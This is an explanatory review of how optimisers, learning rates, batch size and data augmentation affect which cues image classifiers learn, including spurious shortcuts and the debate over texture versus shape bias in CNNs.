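If two weights have gradients of 0.5 and 0.005 and the learning rate is 0.01, SGD moves them by 0.005 and 0.00005. At Adam's first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals $|g|$, so both weights move by 0.01. The size of later steps depends on how consistent the gradient is. If it is +1 at the first step and −1 at the second, the second step is about a twentieth as long as the first. With both averages switched off ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$), every weight moves by the same amount at every step, and the sign of its gradient determines the direction. This version of Adam is called sign descent.

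Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a layer's whole weight matrix. The gradient of a matrix can be split into components, each of which pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs and has a strength. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps, splits the average $M$ in this way and sets every non-zero strength to one:

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,U V^\top.$$

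$U$ and $V$ hold the patterns, and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths that Muon discards. Computing the split exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Adam usually updates the parameters that don't belong to such a matrix.

Adam and Muon can treat the same gradient very differently. Both of these gradient matrices have components of strength 3 and 1:

$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

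In $G_1$, each component is a single entry. In $G_2$, the strong component responds to the sum of the two inputs and the weak one to their difference.

| Optimiser | Strengths in the update from $G_1$ | Strengths in the update from $G_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Adam, first step | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Muon, first step | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

All four entries of $G_2$ are positive, so Adam's first step changes all four weights equally and the weak component disappears from the update. Adam evens out the size of the update across individual weights, which helps a weak pattern only if the pattern lines up with individual weights, while Muon evens it out across the patterns themselves.

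### The two components under Muon

In the two-layer linear network from earlier, gradient descent brought the component of strength 3 to half its final size when the component of strength 1 had reached only 1.4% of its own. Dragutinović and colleagues give the corresponding solution for Spectral GD, a version of Muon with an exact split and no averaging over steps. Every component of the update has strength one, so the two weights $b$ and $c$ behind each component grow at a constant rate of 1 until their product reaches $s$. Starting from almost zero, the learned amount is

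$$a(t) = \min(t^2,\, s),$$

and the component is finished at $t = \sqrt{s}$.

| Time | Strong component ($s = 3$) | Weak component ($s = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 (8%) | 0.25 (25%) |
| 1.0 | 1.00 (33%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| 1.5 | 2.25 (75%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| 1.73 | 3.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |

The two components grow at the same rate, so the weaker one finishes first because it has less far to go. The time needed to learn a component of strength $s$ rises with $\sqrt{s}$ under this optimiser, whereas under gradient descent it is proportional to $1/s$.

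The times in this table can't be compared with those for gradient descent. For both optimisers, $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, but the learning rate means something different for each. Multiplying the loss by ten would make gradient descent ten times faster but wouldn't affect Spectral GD, which ignores the size of the gradient. Only the order and the shape of the curves are comparable.

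Because Spectral GD ignores the size of the gradient, it overshoots near the end of training. It still takes a full-sized step to correct a component when the remaining error is tiny. In simulations, Dragutinović and colleagues saw the learned amounts oscillate around their targets, and adding momentum did not stop the oscillation.

Both optimisers reach the same solution in this example because the network has only one best solution. The choice of optimiser can change the trained network only when several solutions fit the training data, as they do when an image contains more than one predictive cue.

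### What equal steps do to a starved cue

The earlier two-layer model had two perfect cues, one of size 3 and one of size 1. Under gradient descent, the weak cue contributed 0.017 to the score by the time the strong one contributed 4.6. Under sign descent, all the weights grow at the same speed, so the contributions grow roughly as $3t^2$ and $t^2$. When the strong cue contributes 4.6, the weak one contributes about 1.6. The weak cue alone would then give the correct class a probability of 83%, compared with just over 50% under gradient descent.

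The strong cue still contributes more, so if the two cues disagree in a new image, the network follows the strong one under either rule. But after sign descent, the network has also learned to use the weaker cue.

### A straight boundary and a bent one

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that a similar difference arises in a network with ReLU units. Their data are clusters of points in a plane. The "no" class is a single cluster on the left, centred on the horizontal axis. The "yes" class has two clusters on the right, one above the axis and one below. In one simulation, the "no" cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the "yes" clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3).

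A vertical line separates the classes fairly well using only the horizontal coordinate, but the best boundary bends to the left above and below the axis. For example, the point (−0.15, 0.3) is equally far from the upper "yes" centre and the "no" centre, so the boundary should pass through or near it.

With gradient descent, all the hidden units ended up pointing left or right along the horizontal axis, and the boundary was a straight vertical line. With Adam, the units ended up pointing left, diagonally up to the right, or diagonally down to the right, and the boundary was bent.

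The proof covers gradient descent with tiny steps and sign descent. For a unit that adds to the "yes" score, the gradient always points closer to the horizontal axis than the unit does, so gradient descent keeps turning the unit towards the axis. The gradient's vertical part is smaller than its horizontal part but not zero, so sign descent, which makes the two parts equal, moves the unit at 45 degrees. For units that subtract from the "yes" score, the vertical steps alternate between up and down and cancel out, so these units end up pointing left.

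Both theorems assume unlimited data, two inputs, fixed output weights and clusters with the same spread in every direction. The horizontal distance between the classes must be at least twice the vertical offset of the "yes" clusters. For gradient descent, that offset must be at least 0.8 times the spread. For sign descent, it must be between 0.8 and 1.5 times the spread, and the starting weights must be vanishingly small. The simulation above showed the same pattern with an offset of three times the spread, which exceeds the limit in the sign descent theorem, so that limit is probably more a limitation of the proof than of the effect.

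The theorems also assume a loss that is linear in the score, so the error never shrinks, however well the network does. The direction of the gradient is enough to explain why gradient descent ignores the vertical coordinate here. Gradient starvation can't be the reason, because it works through a shrinking error.

A third theorem shows that, under further conditions on the clusters, the kind of bent boundary that sign descent learns makes fewer test errors than the straight one. Across several simulations, Vasudeva and colleagues found a small improvement, with Adam's accuracy between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points higher.

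The contrast is also weaker when the clusters shrink to single points. With the same proportions as in the simulation, the formulas for that case predict that about 15% of units take a diagonal direction under gradient descent and about 30% under sign descent. Both boundaries bend, though by different amounts.

### Images with a misleading cue

Vasudeva and colleagues added a small coloured patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits, red for the digit 0 and green for 1 and 2. They trained a two-layer network on these images and swapped the colours for testing. The network scored 86% when trained with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. The Adam-trained network's answers also matched those of a purely linear model less often (84% against 95.5%), which is consistent with a more curved boundary.

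They then used the stacked images of a digit and a photograph, but now the digit matched the label in only 95% of training images, while the photograph always did. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of label and misleading cue where the network was least accurate. It also includes two sets of ordinary photographs. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water, and the background usually matches the type of bird. CelebA is the collection of celebrity faces, where few of the blond people are men.

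| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph, ResNet-18 | 0.8 ± 0.4% | 14.2 ± 3.2% |
| The same networks, last layer refitted | 71.0 ± 0.6% | 84.7 ± 0.2% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |

Adam's 14.2% is better than SGD's 0.8%, but guessing would give 50%. The network trained with Adam still followed the digit in most images where the two halves disagreed. The second row shows a more useful difference. Refitting only the last layer, on images in which the digit no longer predicted the label, raised accuracy to 84.7% for Adam and 71.0% for SGD, so Adam had left more usable information about the photograph in the representation. In the two-cue calculation, too, the weak cue is present but the strong one determines the answer.

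When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, there were so few exceptions to the shortcut that the optimiser made almost no difference to the network's answers before refitting. Worst-group accuracy with Adam fell to 0.2%. Refitting the last layer still brought it up to 71.4%, compared with 60.4% for SGD.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is much weaker. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gaps in worst-group accuracy between Adam and SGD are 1.5 and 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs, although Vasudeva and colleagues call Adam's results significantly better across their benchmarks. They also tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Adam on these two datasets, but used a single published setting for SGD. Both networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so many of their features existed before either optimiser started. Adam's clear gains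 were on two text datasets, where it improved worst-group accuracy by about 13 and 26 points.

On the hair-colour task, the ordinary ResNet-50 of Pezeshki and colleagues classified 40.4% of blond men correctly, compared with 67.6% for the worst group of the SGD network here. The newer work kept the version of each network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, which may explain part of the difference. If so, how people choose which version to keep matters far more on this task than whether they train with SGD or Adam.

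A test on strings of 50 bits shows how SGD and Adam can differ over the course of training. One bit predicted the label 90% of the time, and a rule that combined eight others always did. With both optimisers, the network picked up the single bit early. With SGD, it kept relying on that bit while it slowly learned part of the rule, whereas with Adam, the bit's influence faded as the network came to rely on the rule. Test accuracy was 97.9% for Adam and 89.6% for SGD. When the starting weights were drawn differently, the gap shrank to 97.3% against 95.6%, so the size of Adam's advantage also depends on how the weights are initialised.

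### When the stronger cue is the right one

In all of these tests, the misleading cue was the strong, easy one. Dragutinović and colleagues instead used a very small cue, adding one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position identifying the digit. They trained a small convolutional network on these images with SGD, Adam or Muon, choosing the best learning rate for each optimiser, and then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

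Under SGD, the network relied on the digit alone for much longer. Its accuracy on images without the pixel rose to its peak in step with its accuracy on ordinary test images. Under Muon, the two accuracies diverged before that peak, so by then the network was already using the pixel to some extent. When the digit and the pixel indicated different classes, the finished SGD network followed the digit more often, while the finished Muon network followed the pixel more often. Continuing the run for 100 epochs did not reverse the SGD network's tendency to follow the digit.

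A linear probe could recover both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer throughout training with either optimiser. In this experiment, the choice of optimiser changed what the network relied on.

The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness. When it was faint, SGD gave the best accuracy on digits without the pixel. As it became brighter, Muon overtook SGD. They found the same pattern when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, this time using images in which the two cues disagreed. Gradient descent favours the stronger feature, so it helps when the digit is stronger and does harm once the pixel is. (These comparisons use each network's best moment during training. Finding that moment requires test images that expose the shortcut, which people often don't have.)

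Dragutinović and colleagues present this as a correction to the claim that richer learning protects against shortcuts, and they seem to be right. Adam also did worse than SGD in their pixel test, although it had done better in the coloured-patch test of Vasudeva and colleagues. The strength of the cue may explain the difference, since four coloured pixels are easier to pick up than one faint one. In the two-cue calculation, learning more of the weak cue can likewise help or hurt, depending on which cue is the shortcut. If the cue of size 1 is a watermark and the cue of size 3 is the animal, raising the weak cue's contribution from 0.017 to 1.6 makes the network worse.

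Equal growth explains why the network learned the pixel earlier with Muon, but it doesn't by itself explain why the trained network followed the pixel more often than the digit.

Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding structure that its tasks share. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input channels and seven output channels connected by a shared hidden layer. The task was the same for every pair of input and output channels, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD and Spectral GD fitted those 14 equally well, but the network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35, while the one trained with Spectral GD failed on most of them. The hidden layer used about four directions with SGD, the number the task needs, and many more with Spectral GD.

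A small transformer trained on number sequences gave a similar result, but SGD, too, failed to find the shared rule when the researchers switched to the usual classification loss or added the normalisation layers that most transformers have.

Much of this evidence comes from toy tasks. The experiments with Muon and Spectral GD each took minutes on a single graphics processor, and the proofs apply to linear networks and simplified attention. The theorems about Adam concern points in a plane. Of the two papers, only the one that favours Adam uses photographs, and its clear result on them comes from small stacked images. Changing the optimiser did little to reduce reliance on shortcuts in the image experiments by Şirin and colleagues and by Yunis.

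### Muon on ImageNet

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SGD, Muon and AdamW on full-sized classifiers. AdamW is a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The team trained two networks on ImageNet: ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) for 100 epochs, and ViT-S (22 million), a smaller relative of ViT-B, for 300 epochs. For each network, all three optimisers had the same training budget and the same procedure for choosing their settings.

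The networks trained with Muon were more accurate than the others on ImageNet-C, a set of validation images with added noise, blur and similar damage. They also did better when the researchers froze them and trained only a new linear classifier for a different set of images. Linear probes separated the classes by a wider margin in the Muon networks at nearly every layer. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

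Ruan and colleagues connect the second result to effective rank, which measures how many directions a layer's activity spreads over. By a common definition, two equally strong directions have an effective rank of 2, which falls to about 1.75 if their strengths are 3 and 1. Muon produced higher effective ranks than Adam or SGD.

Ruan and colleagues analyse a simple one-layer problem in which each class has one component of its own and one it shares with related classes. A husky, for instance, has features common to all dogs and a few that distinguish it from a malamute. Gradient descent and Adam leave a larger imbalance between the two components than Muon does. Ruan and colleagues prove that, as a result, a model trained with Muon has a larger margin and a higher effective rank at the same training loss. This would help with new tasks that depend on fine distinctions.

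A high effective rank is not always a good sign. In the task with seven channels, Spectral GD also learned hidden weights with a high effective rank, but alongside memorisation of separate answers. More directions help if a later task can use them. Better accuracy on noisy images does not show that the network relies less on backgrounds or watermarks, because noise leaves many shortcuts in place. The study is good evidence that the optimiser changes the features of an ImageNet classifier, but it does not test which visual cues determine the answers.

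Adversarial training, in which each training image carries a small change designed to make the network fail, gave a different ranking. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a form of Muon was consistently stronger than AdamW on CIFAR-10 and competitive with SGD. On ImageNet, SGD did best. The paper suggests that Muon needs more careful tuning at that scale and does not rule out a better result, so the comparison reflects the search for settings as much as the optimisers themselves.

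### Learning rate

An optimiser's settings can also change which cue a network uses. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at different learning rates on artificial images, altered photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA. In one dataset, each image contains two handwritten digits. The left digit is the label, and the brighter digit on the right matches it in all but 2.5% of the training images. Networks trained with high learning rates responded more to the left digit and did better on test images in which the right digit no longer predicted the label.

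They trace the effect to rare images that contradict the shortcut and that the network misclassifies with great confidence. To see why confidence matters, suppose a two-class network answers from the shortcut alone and gives its answer a probability $p$. The 97.5% of images that fit the shortcut each have an error of $1-p$, and the other 2.5% each have an error of $p$. At $p = 0.975$, the two groups have equal total errors, and a shortcut-only network that takes small steps would settle there. If large steps push the confidence up to 0.999, the rare images supply about 26 times as much error as all the others combined, so most of the next update comes from them.

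The benefit appeared with different network designs and optimisers. This complicates the comparison between SGD and Adam on the stacked images, where Vasudeva and colleagues used one starting learning rate for each (0.001 and 0.0001). Part of the gap might come from SGD's learning rate rather than its update rule. Testing several rates for both optimisers would show how much.

Barsbey and colleagues extended the analysis to ordinary classification, including ImageNet. They argue that high learning rates improve accuracy there partly because the images contain rare, hidden shortcuts, such as backgrounds that usually appear with one class. Their evidence is that accuracy losses are associated with vulnerability to these shortcuts, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds or removes a known shortcut.

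High learning rates also made the networks more compressible, so the researchers could remove more units without losing accuracy. This is compatible with the Muon study, which linked better features to activity spread over more directions, because a layer can have many silent units and still spread its activity evenly over the rest. But neither compressibility nor spread-out activity seems to be a reliable sign of good features.

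### Batch size

Batch size affects features partly by changing how often an update includes exceptions to a shortcut. If 2.5% of images contradict the shortcut, about 44% of batches of 32 contain none of them, compared with 0.15% of batches of 256. Small batches therefore produce more variable updates, with occasional large corrections. A larger batch also means fewer updates per epoch, and engineers often raise the learning rate to compensate. An experiment that changes both batch size and learning rate can't show which one altered the features.

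Small batches can also undo much of the evening-out of step sizes across weights that distinguishes Adam from SGD. Suppose one weight has an average gradient of 1 and another has 0.1, and each batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Under sign descent, the first weight moves the right way 84% of the time and the second 54% of the time. Their average steps are 0.68 and 0.08 of a full step, a ratio of more than eight to one, close to SGD's ten to one. A batch 100 times larger reduces the noise to 0.1, which makes the average steps 1.00 and 0.68, a ratio of about 1.5 to one. Adam also averages gradients over steps, which offsets some of the noise from small batches.

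The experiment with clusters fits this calculation. When Vasudeva and colleagues repeated it with batches of 50 instead of all 5,000 points at once, Adam's boundary was still more bent than SGD's, but less bent than with the full data. This is a small test in two dimensions, and it does not show how strong the effect is at the batch sizes people use for ImageNet.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

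A set of weights is in a flat region of the loss if small changes to the weights hardly raise it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for such regions by computing the gradient at a slightly worse point. It first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, measures the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}\right).$$

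In the two-cue model, SAM's first move mostly weakens the strong cue, because its weights have the largest gradients. When the strong cue's two weights are both 1 and the weak cue's are both 0.1, the error is 0.047. With $\rho = 0.2$, SAM temporarily lowers the strong weights to 0.86 and the weak ones to 0.095, which raises the error to 0.098. The update therefore uses an error about twice as large, so learning continues for longer. In proportion to their size, the strong weights also grow 2.7 times as fast as the weak ones, compared with 3 times without SAM. SAM reduces starvation a little in this example, but far less than sign descent does.

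It is doubtful that flatness leads to better features in real classifiers. Vasudeva and colleagues cite earlier findings that SGD tends to reach flatter solutions than Adam, and that flatness can go with better accuracy on familiar data but does not reliably predict accuracy when the data change. Flatter solutions can even be less accurate on changed data. Their stacked-image results are consistent with this, since Adam did better there. Flatness describes how little the loss changes when the weights change, so a network that relies entirely on a background could have a very flat loss as long as that background keeps predicting the label.

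## Did training make image classifiers prefer texture to shape?

The best-known claim about what image classifiers rely on is that they use texture more than shape, recognising a cat more by its fur than by its outline. Texture and shape occur in almost every photograph, unlike artificial cues such as coloured patches and stitched digits. Researchers have tested people and networks on the same pictures.

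Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) could classify images whose shapes had been scrambled, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. These results didn't fit what many researchers used to assume, which was that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects, so that the later layers recognise shapes. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each unit receives only a small square of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet images.

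### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers rely more on shape or texture by making images in which the two indicate different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They then used an algorithm called style transfer to redraw the objects in the textures of other categories. One of these "cue-conflict" images shows a cat with an elephant's skin.

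Ten people each saw these images for 200 milliseconds at a time and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what they had seen. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape} + \text{answers matching the texture}}.$$

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the cases that counted. ResNet-50 chose the shape in 22.1% and the texture in the other 77.9%. Three older networks chose the shape in between 17.2% and 42.9% of cases.

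Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training images. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left most outlines visible but made texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary ImageNet had a shape bias of 81% after 60 epochs on these stylised images. The preference for texture was therefore reversible, and the architecture did not require it.

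The architecture can still limit which features a network uses. The BagNet with 9-pixel squares reached only 10% top-five accuracy on the stylised images, compared with 79% for ResNet-50, because no square that small contains an outline. ResNet-50 could use outlines, but training on ordinary photographs did little to make it learn them because texture already predicts most labels, which is consistent with gradient starvation. Training the network only on stylised images, however, lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%.

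### Objective, architecture or augmentation?

The results with stylised images show that training can change the preference, but not which part of ordinary training produces it, because standard classifiers aren't trained on such images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested the possible causes one by one in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

They first checked whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the label. On large letters made of small letters, where both tasks are equally solvable, the networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The preference for texture therefore seemed to come from training on ImageNet.

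One cause of the preference for texture was random cropping, a standard augmentation that cuts a rectangle out of each training image and enlarges it. The rectangle covers 8% to 100% of the original area, and if all sizes in that range are equally likely, about 46% of crops show less than half of the image. Such a crop often loses a cat's outline but keeps plenty of fur. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with a fixed crop from the centre, and three other networks also had a lower shape bias with random crops. Random cropping also raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%, so people who choose training recipes by accuracy will keep it and get a stronger texture preference as a side effect.

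Other augmentations had the opposite effect. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| ResNet-50 recipe | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
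| + augmentation applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled and texture answers fell by half, all without stylised images.

The training objective mattered less than it first appeared to. SimCLR trains a network without class labels to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. But SimCLR also uses colour distortion and blur, and a network trained on labels with the same augmentation scored 40.4%. Another label-free task, guessing how far an image has been rotated, gave 32.3%. The ratio rose mostly because texture answers dropped from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape answers hardly changed (13.5% to 14.2%).

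Architecture had small effects too. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the visual cortex scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. In a separate search over training settings on 16 broad categories, higher learning rates were associated with more shape answers. Barsbey and colleagues later found that high learning rates similarly reduced reliance on shortcuts.

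The networks that classified images by texture also contained information about shape, another case of a feature that had little influence on a network's answers. When shape and texture conflicted, linear probes on ResNet-50's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 66.2% of images and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

### Objections to the conflicting images

All these numbers come from one set of test images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to them in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

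Their first point is that the textures also contain colour and small shapes. If a texture is made of rows of bottles, a network that labels it "bottle" may have recognised a shape.

The second objection is that style transfer gives texture an advantage in area, because it covers the background as well as the object. A network like ResNet-50 averages its last layer over the whole image, so texture can add to the class score from every position, whereas the outline occupies only some of them. In a control experiment that supports this objection, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture became weaker, although people still mostly chose the shape.

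Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, so someone unsure what to report could have matched the outline in the image to the outline on the icon. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own study but didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with those names, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The human score may be 95.9% simply because many of the textures are hard to recognise. When the original researchers told people to ignore shape and name the texture, they answered correctly only 14.2% of the time, according to a reanalysis by Hermann and colleagues. For *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had 88 people classify images from the same set. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

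The ratio can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. When they let the networks answer with any ImageNet class, instead of only the test's categories, the CNNs on average named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. Texture was still ahead, but most answers matched neither cue, so these images are a poor guide to how the networks handle ordinary photographs.

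### Preferring a cue and needing it

Even perfect cue-conflict images would measure which cue a network prefers when texture and shape disagree, not how much its accuracy relies on each cue. Suppose texture adds 3 to the score of the class it indicates and shape adds 2. Given a cat with elephant skin, the network scores "elephant" at 3 and "cat" at 2, so it always follows the texture in such conflicts. But if someone removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still scores 2 and every other class scores 0, so losing the texture doesn't reduce the network's accuracy.

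Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid and pieces about 37 pixels wide. This destroys the overall outline as well.
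- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. Fine patterns fade, and strong edges mostly survive.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, with four altered versions of each photograph alongside the original. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted as correct if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

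| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With weakened texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT-B | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
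| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. People also relied most on local shape, but kept 76% of their accuracy without it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a preference for texture in the older test.

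The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with the global shape of the object, and the newer results also show that the standard network still classifies images fairly well when the large pieces of an object are in the wrong places. Both findings suggest that networks rely on small-scale structure. The studies differ on whether to call it texture or local shape, and a rosette on a leopard or a bottle in a row of bottles could reasonably be called either.

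### How much of each cue did the researchers remove?

Comparing the columns of the table is only fair if each alteration removed a similar amount of useful information, which is doubtful. By the study's own measures, the texture filter left about half of the fine detail, while shuffling with the finer grid left only 15% to 21% of the original edge structure in place. These measures also aren't on a common scale. Moving a whole photograph sideways by five pixels makes the edge measures drop sharply, although the object in it is still easy to recognise.

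Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the amounts. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate how well the 16 categories separate. Let $J$ be the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. The damage done by an alteration is then

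$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}},$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If $J$ falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. They weakened texture with ordinary blur and disrupted shape by bending the image along a grid. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under bending, which suggests stronger reliance on texture than on shape.

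This reverses the ranking but doesn't settle the question. Bending an image smoothly leaves ears and wheels intact, so it may test global shape more than the local shape that mattered most in the shuffling experiment. Blur also softens the edges that define shapes. The damage scale comes from a method that can use up to 512 dimensions to separate only 800 images, and fits to so few images tend to make the original categories look better separated than they are. Whether a standard CNN relies more on texture or on shape seems to depend on how researchers remove each cue and how much of it they remove.

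### One architecture, two recipes

The comparison between the two ResNet-50 networks avoids this problem because both classified the same altered images, so the shuffling removed the same amount of information for each. The networks also have the same architecture and learned from the same collection of photographs. The increase from 28% to 62% without local shape must therefore come from how they were trained. This is the strongest evidence in this debate that training affects which cues a classifier relies on.

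| | Standard recipe | Modern recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD | LAMB, a relative of Adam that also scales the step for each layer |
| Epochs | 100 | 600 |
| Batch size | 256 | 2,048 |
| Augmentation | Random crops and flips | Adds RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing |
| Loss | One choice among 1,000 classes | A separate yes-or-no question for each class |
| Other measures | Weight decay | Label smoothing and randomly skipped blocks, among others |
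| ImageNet accuracy | 74.2% | 80.4% |

RandAugment applies random distortions, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Random erasing blanks out part of the image. With so many differences at once, the comparison can't show which one mattered. Even the amount of training is hard to compare, since the modern recipe shows the network six times as many images but, because of its larger batches, makes fewer updates (about 375,000 against 500,000). Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the separate contributions still need testing. (Their summary of earlier work also lists cropping among the techniques that increase shape bias, but Hermann and colleagues measured the opposite for standard random crops.)

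CutMix is an obvious possible cause of the modern network's advantage on shuffled images, because it produces training images with square-edged pieces in the wrong place, much like the shuffled test images. The modern network might have become used to this kind of damage without relying less on local shape in normal photographs. A control experiment rules out part of this explanation. The researchers drew the edges of the shuffled pieces onto photographs they had not shuffled. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard network scored 54% and the modern one 55% on these photographs, compared with 7% and 34% when the pieces were actually shuffled. The modern network's advantage therefore did not come from tolerating the lines, but it could still have learned from CutMix to cope with misplaced pieces.

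The other networks in the study are weak evidence for the same conclusion. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues collected, the four networks trained without CutMix kept between 22% and 42% of their accuracy when local shape was removed, and the eight trained with it kept between 44% and 76%. The networks differ in many other ways, and the settings come from scattered sources that may be incomplete. Training one ResNet-50 for each ingredient, with everything else unchanged, would be a much better test.

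### Networks that don't fit

A modern training recipe is not enough by itself to make a network depend less on local shape. EfficientNet was trained with strong augmentation and a much larger collection of photographs, but it kept only 24% without local shape. MobileNetV3 trained for 600 epochs with RandAugment and kept 22%. ConvMixer kept 44%, which is between the two ResNet-50 networks. MobileNetV3 may be too small to learn several cues well, with 5.4 million parameters, but EfficientNet has 30 million, more than ResNet-50.

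These exceptions may reflect architecture, or differences between training recipes that are all labelled "modern". But the results don't divide cleanly by architecture. ViT-B has no sliding filters beyond its division into patches, yet it kept 64%, almost the same as the modern ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to people, perhaps because of its captions or the 400 million images it was trained on.

### Photographs, tissue and satellite images

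Which features a network relies on depends heavily on its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections of photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images, with only random crops and flips as augmentation. The networks trained on photographs lost the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have none. The networks trained on satellite or aerial images lost far more accuracy than the others when texture was weakened, and they were also fairly sensitive to colour. This makes sense, because fields and housing estates look like repeated patterns from above and have no single outline.

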